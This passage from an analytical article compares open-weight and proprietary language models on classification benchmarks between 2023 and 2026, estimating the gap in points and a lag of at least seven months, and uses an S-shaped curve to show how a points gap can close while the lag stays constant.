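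Whatever the cause, including the last eight tasks greatly exaggerates progress. The best open-weight scores of 2026 average 22.9 points above GPT-4's across all 18 tasks, but only 4.7 points above on the first ten. Even this smaller gain depends on choosing the best open-weight model separately for each task. GLM 5.3, the best single open-weight model of 2026, averages 0.6 points below the 2023 GPT-4 on those ten tasks.

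That last figure probably understates GLM's performance. On character tropes, no model in the 2026 test came within 18 points of GPT-4's 2023 score, which suggests that the test had changed in some way. Without tropes, GLM is 1.7 points ahead. Choosing tasks on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 also favours GPT-4. But the 2026 scores leave out unusable answers, which favours the newer models.

The ten tasks also allow a better comparison of the gap over time:

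| Average lead over the best open-weight score, in points | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| All proprietary models tested | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Open-weight models have closed more than half of their gap with OpenAI on these tasks. But the gap with the best proprietary models is as large as before, because Google and Anthropic have moved ahead of OpenAI. The 2023 average combines a 27-point lead on stance with a 20-point deficit on emotion, and its margin of error is about nine points, so the gap could have narrowed or widened by several points without being detectable in these data.

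### A lower limit for the lag in classification

Two rounds of testing three years apart can't measure the lag in months, but the age of the models in the 2026 round puts it at seven months or more. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, 2026, seven months before Ibrahim and Zaki ran their test. It averages 64.5 on the 18 tasks, compared with 58.7 for the open-weight GLM 5.3. Taking the best open-weight score on each task raises the average only to 61.9.

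The open-weight models in this test were therefore at least seven months behind, a longer lag than most general estimates. The lag could be even longer, because the test included no older proprietary flagships, which might also have beaten them. For open-weight models as a whole, it could be shorter, because Ibrahim and Zaki did not test Kimi K3, which was already available and which Raschka found to be 95 days behind at release.

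Measuring the lag would require running the same tasks on every leading model since about 2024, but proprietary models that have been withdrawn can no longer be tested.

### How a gap can disappear while the lag stays the same

A constant lag in months doesn't imply a constant gap in points on any one task. When a task is new and too hard, neither open-weight nor proprietary models do better than guessing. The gap opens when proprietary models improve first, and it closes again as both approach the highest score the gold labels allow.

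Suppose that guessing on a yes/no task gives an accuracy of 50%, that mistakes in the gold labels limit it to 90%, and that the best proprietary model improves along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy after *t* months = 50 + 40 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − 24)/6))

Open-weight models follow the same curve exactly four months later.

| Month | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
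|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 24 | 70.0 | 63.6 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 40 | 87.4 | 85.2 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 52 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 0.3 | 4 |

Someone who measured only in months 24 and 52 would conclude that open-weight models had caught up, even though they still lagged by as many months as before.

Misinformation seems to be near the end of this curve. In 2023, FLAN agreed with the gold labels (a kappa of 0.55) slightly more than the original annotators agreed with one another (0.51). By 2026, the best proprietary and open-weight models were 0.3 points apart. Empathy is still at the start, since the language models of 2026 did no better than guessing. Semantic change seems to be in the middle. The best zero-shot score rose from 56.9 in 2023 to 84.9 in 2026, but open-weight models were still 8.1 points behind.

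Emotion doesn't fit the curve. FLAN scored 70.8 in 2023, higher than any general-purpose model in 2026, perhaps because its training included similar data. The labels are also poor. Ziems and colleagues examined 50 texts that all the models had got wrong and judged at least 18 of the gold labels to be mistaken.

Cloutier and colleagues describe the same process for benchmarks in general. Developers improve their models until a benchmark no longer separates them, and then the field moves to harder ones, on which the gap reopens. In classification, performance may already have levelled off for a researcher who needs only a yes/no label for a direct question, in which case waiting for a better open-weight model would bring little improvement. Newer tasks can still show large gaps, as Mehra and colleagues found with accounting passages.
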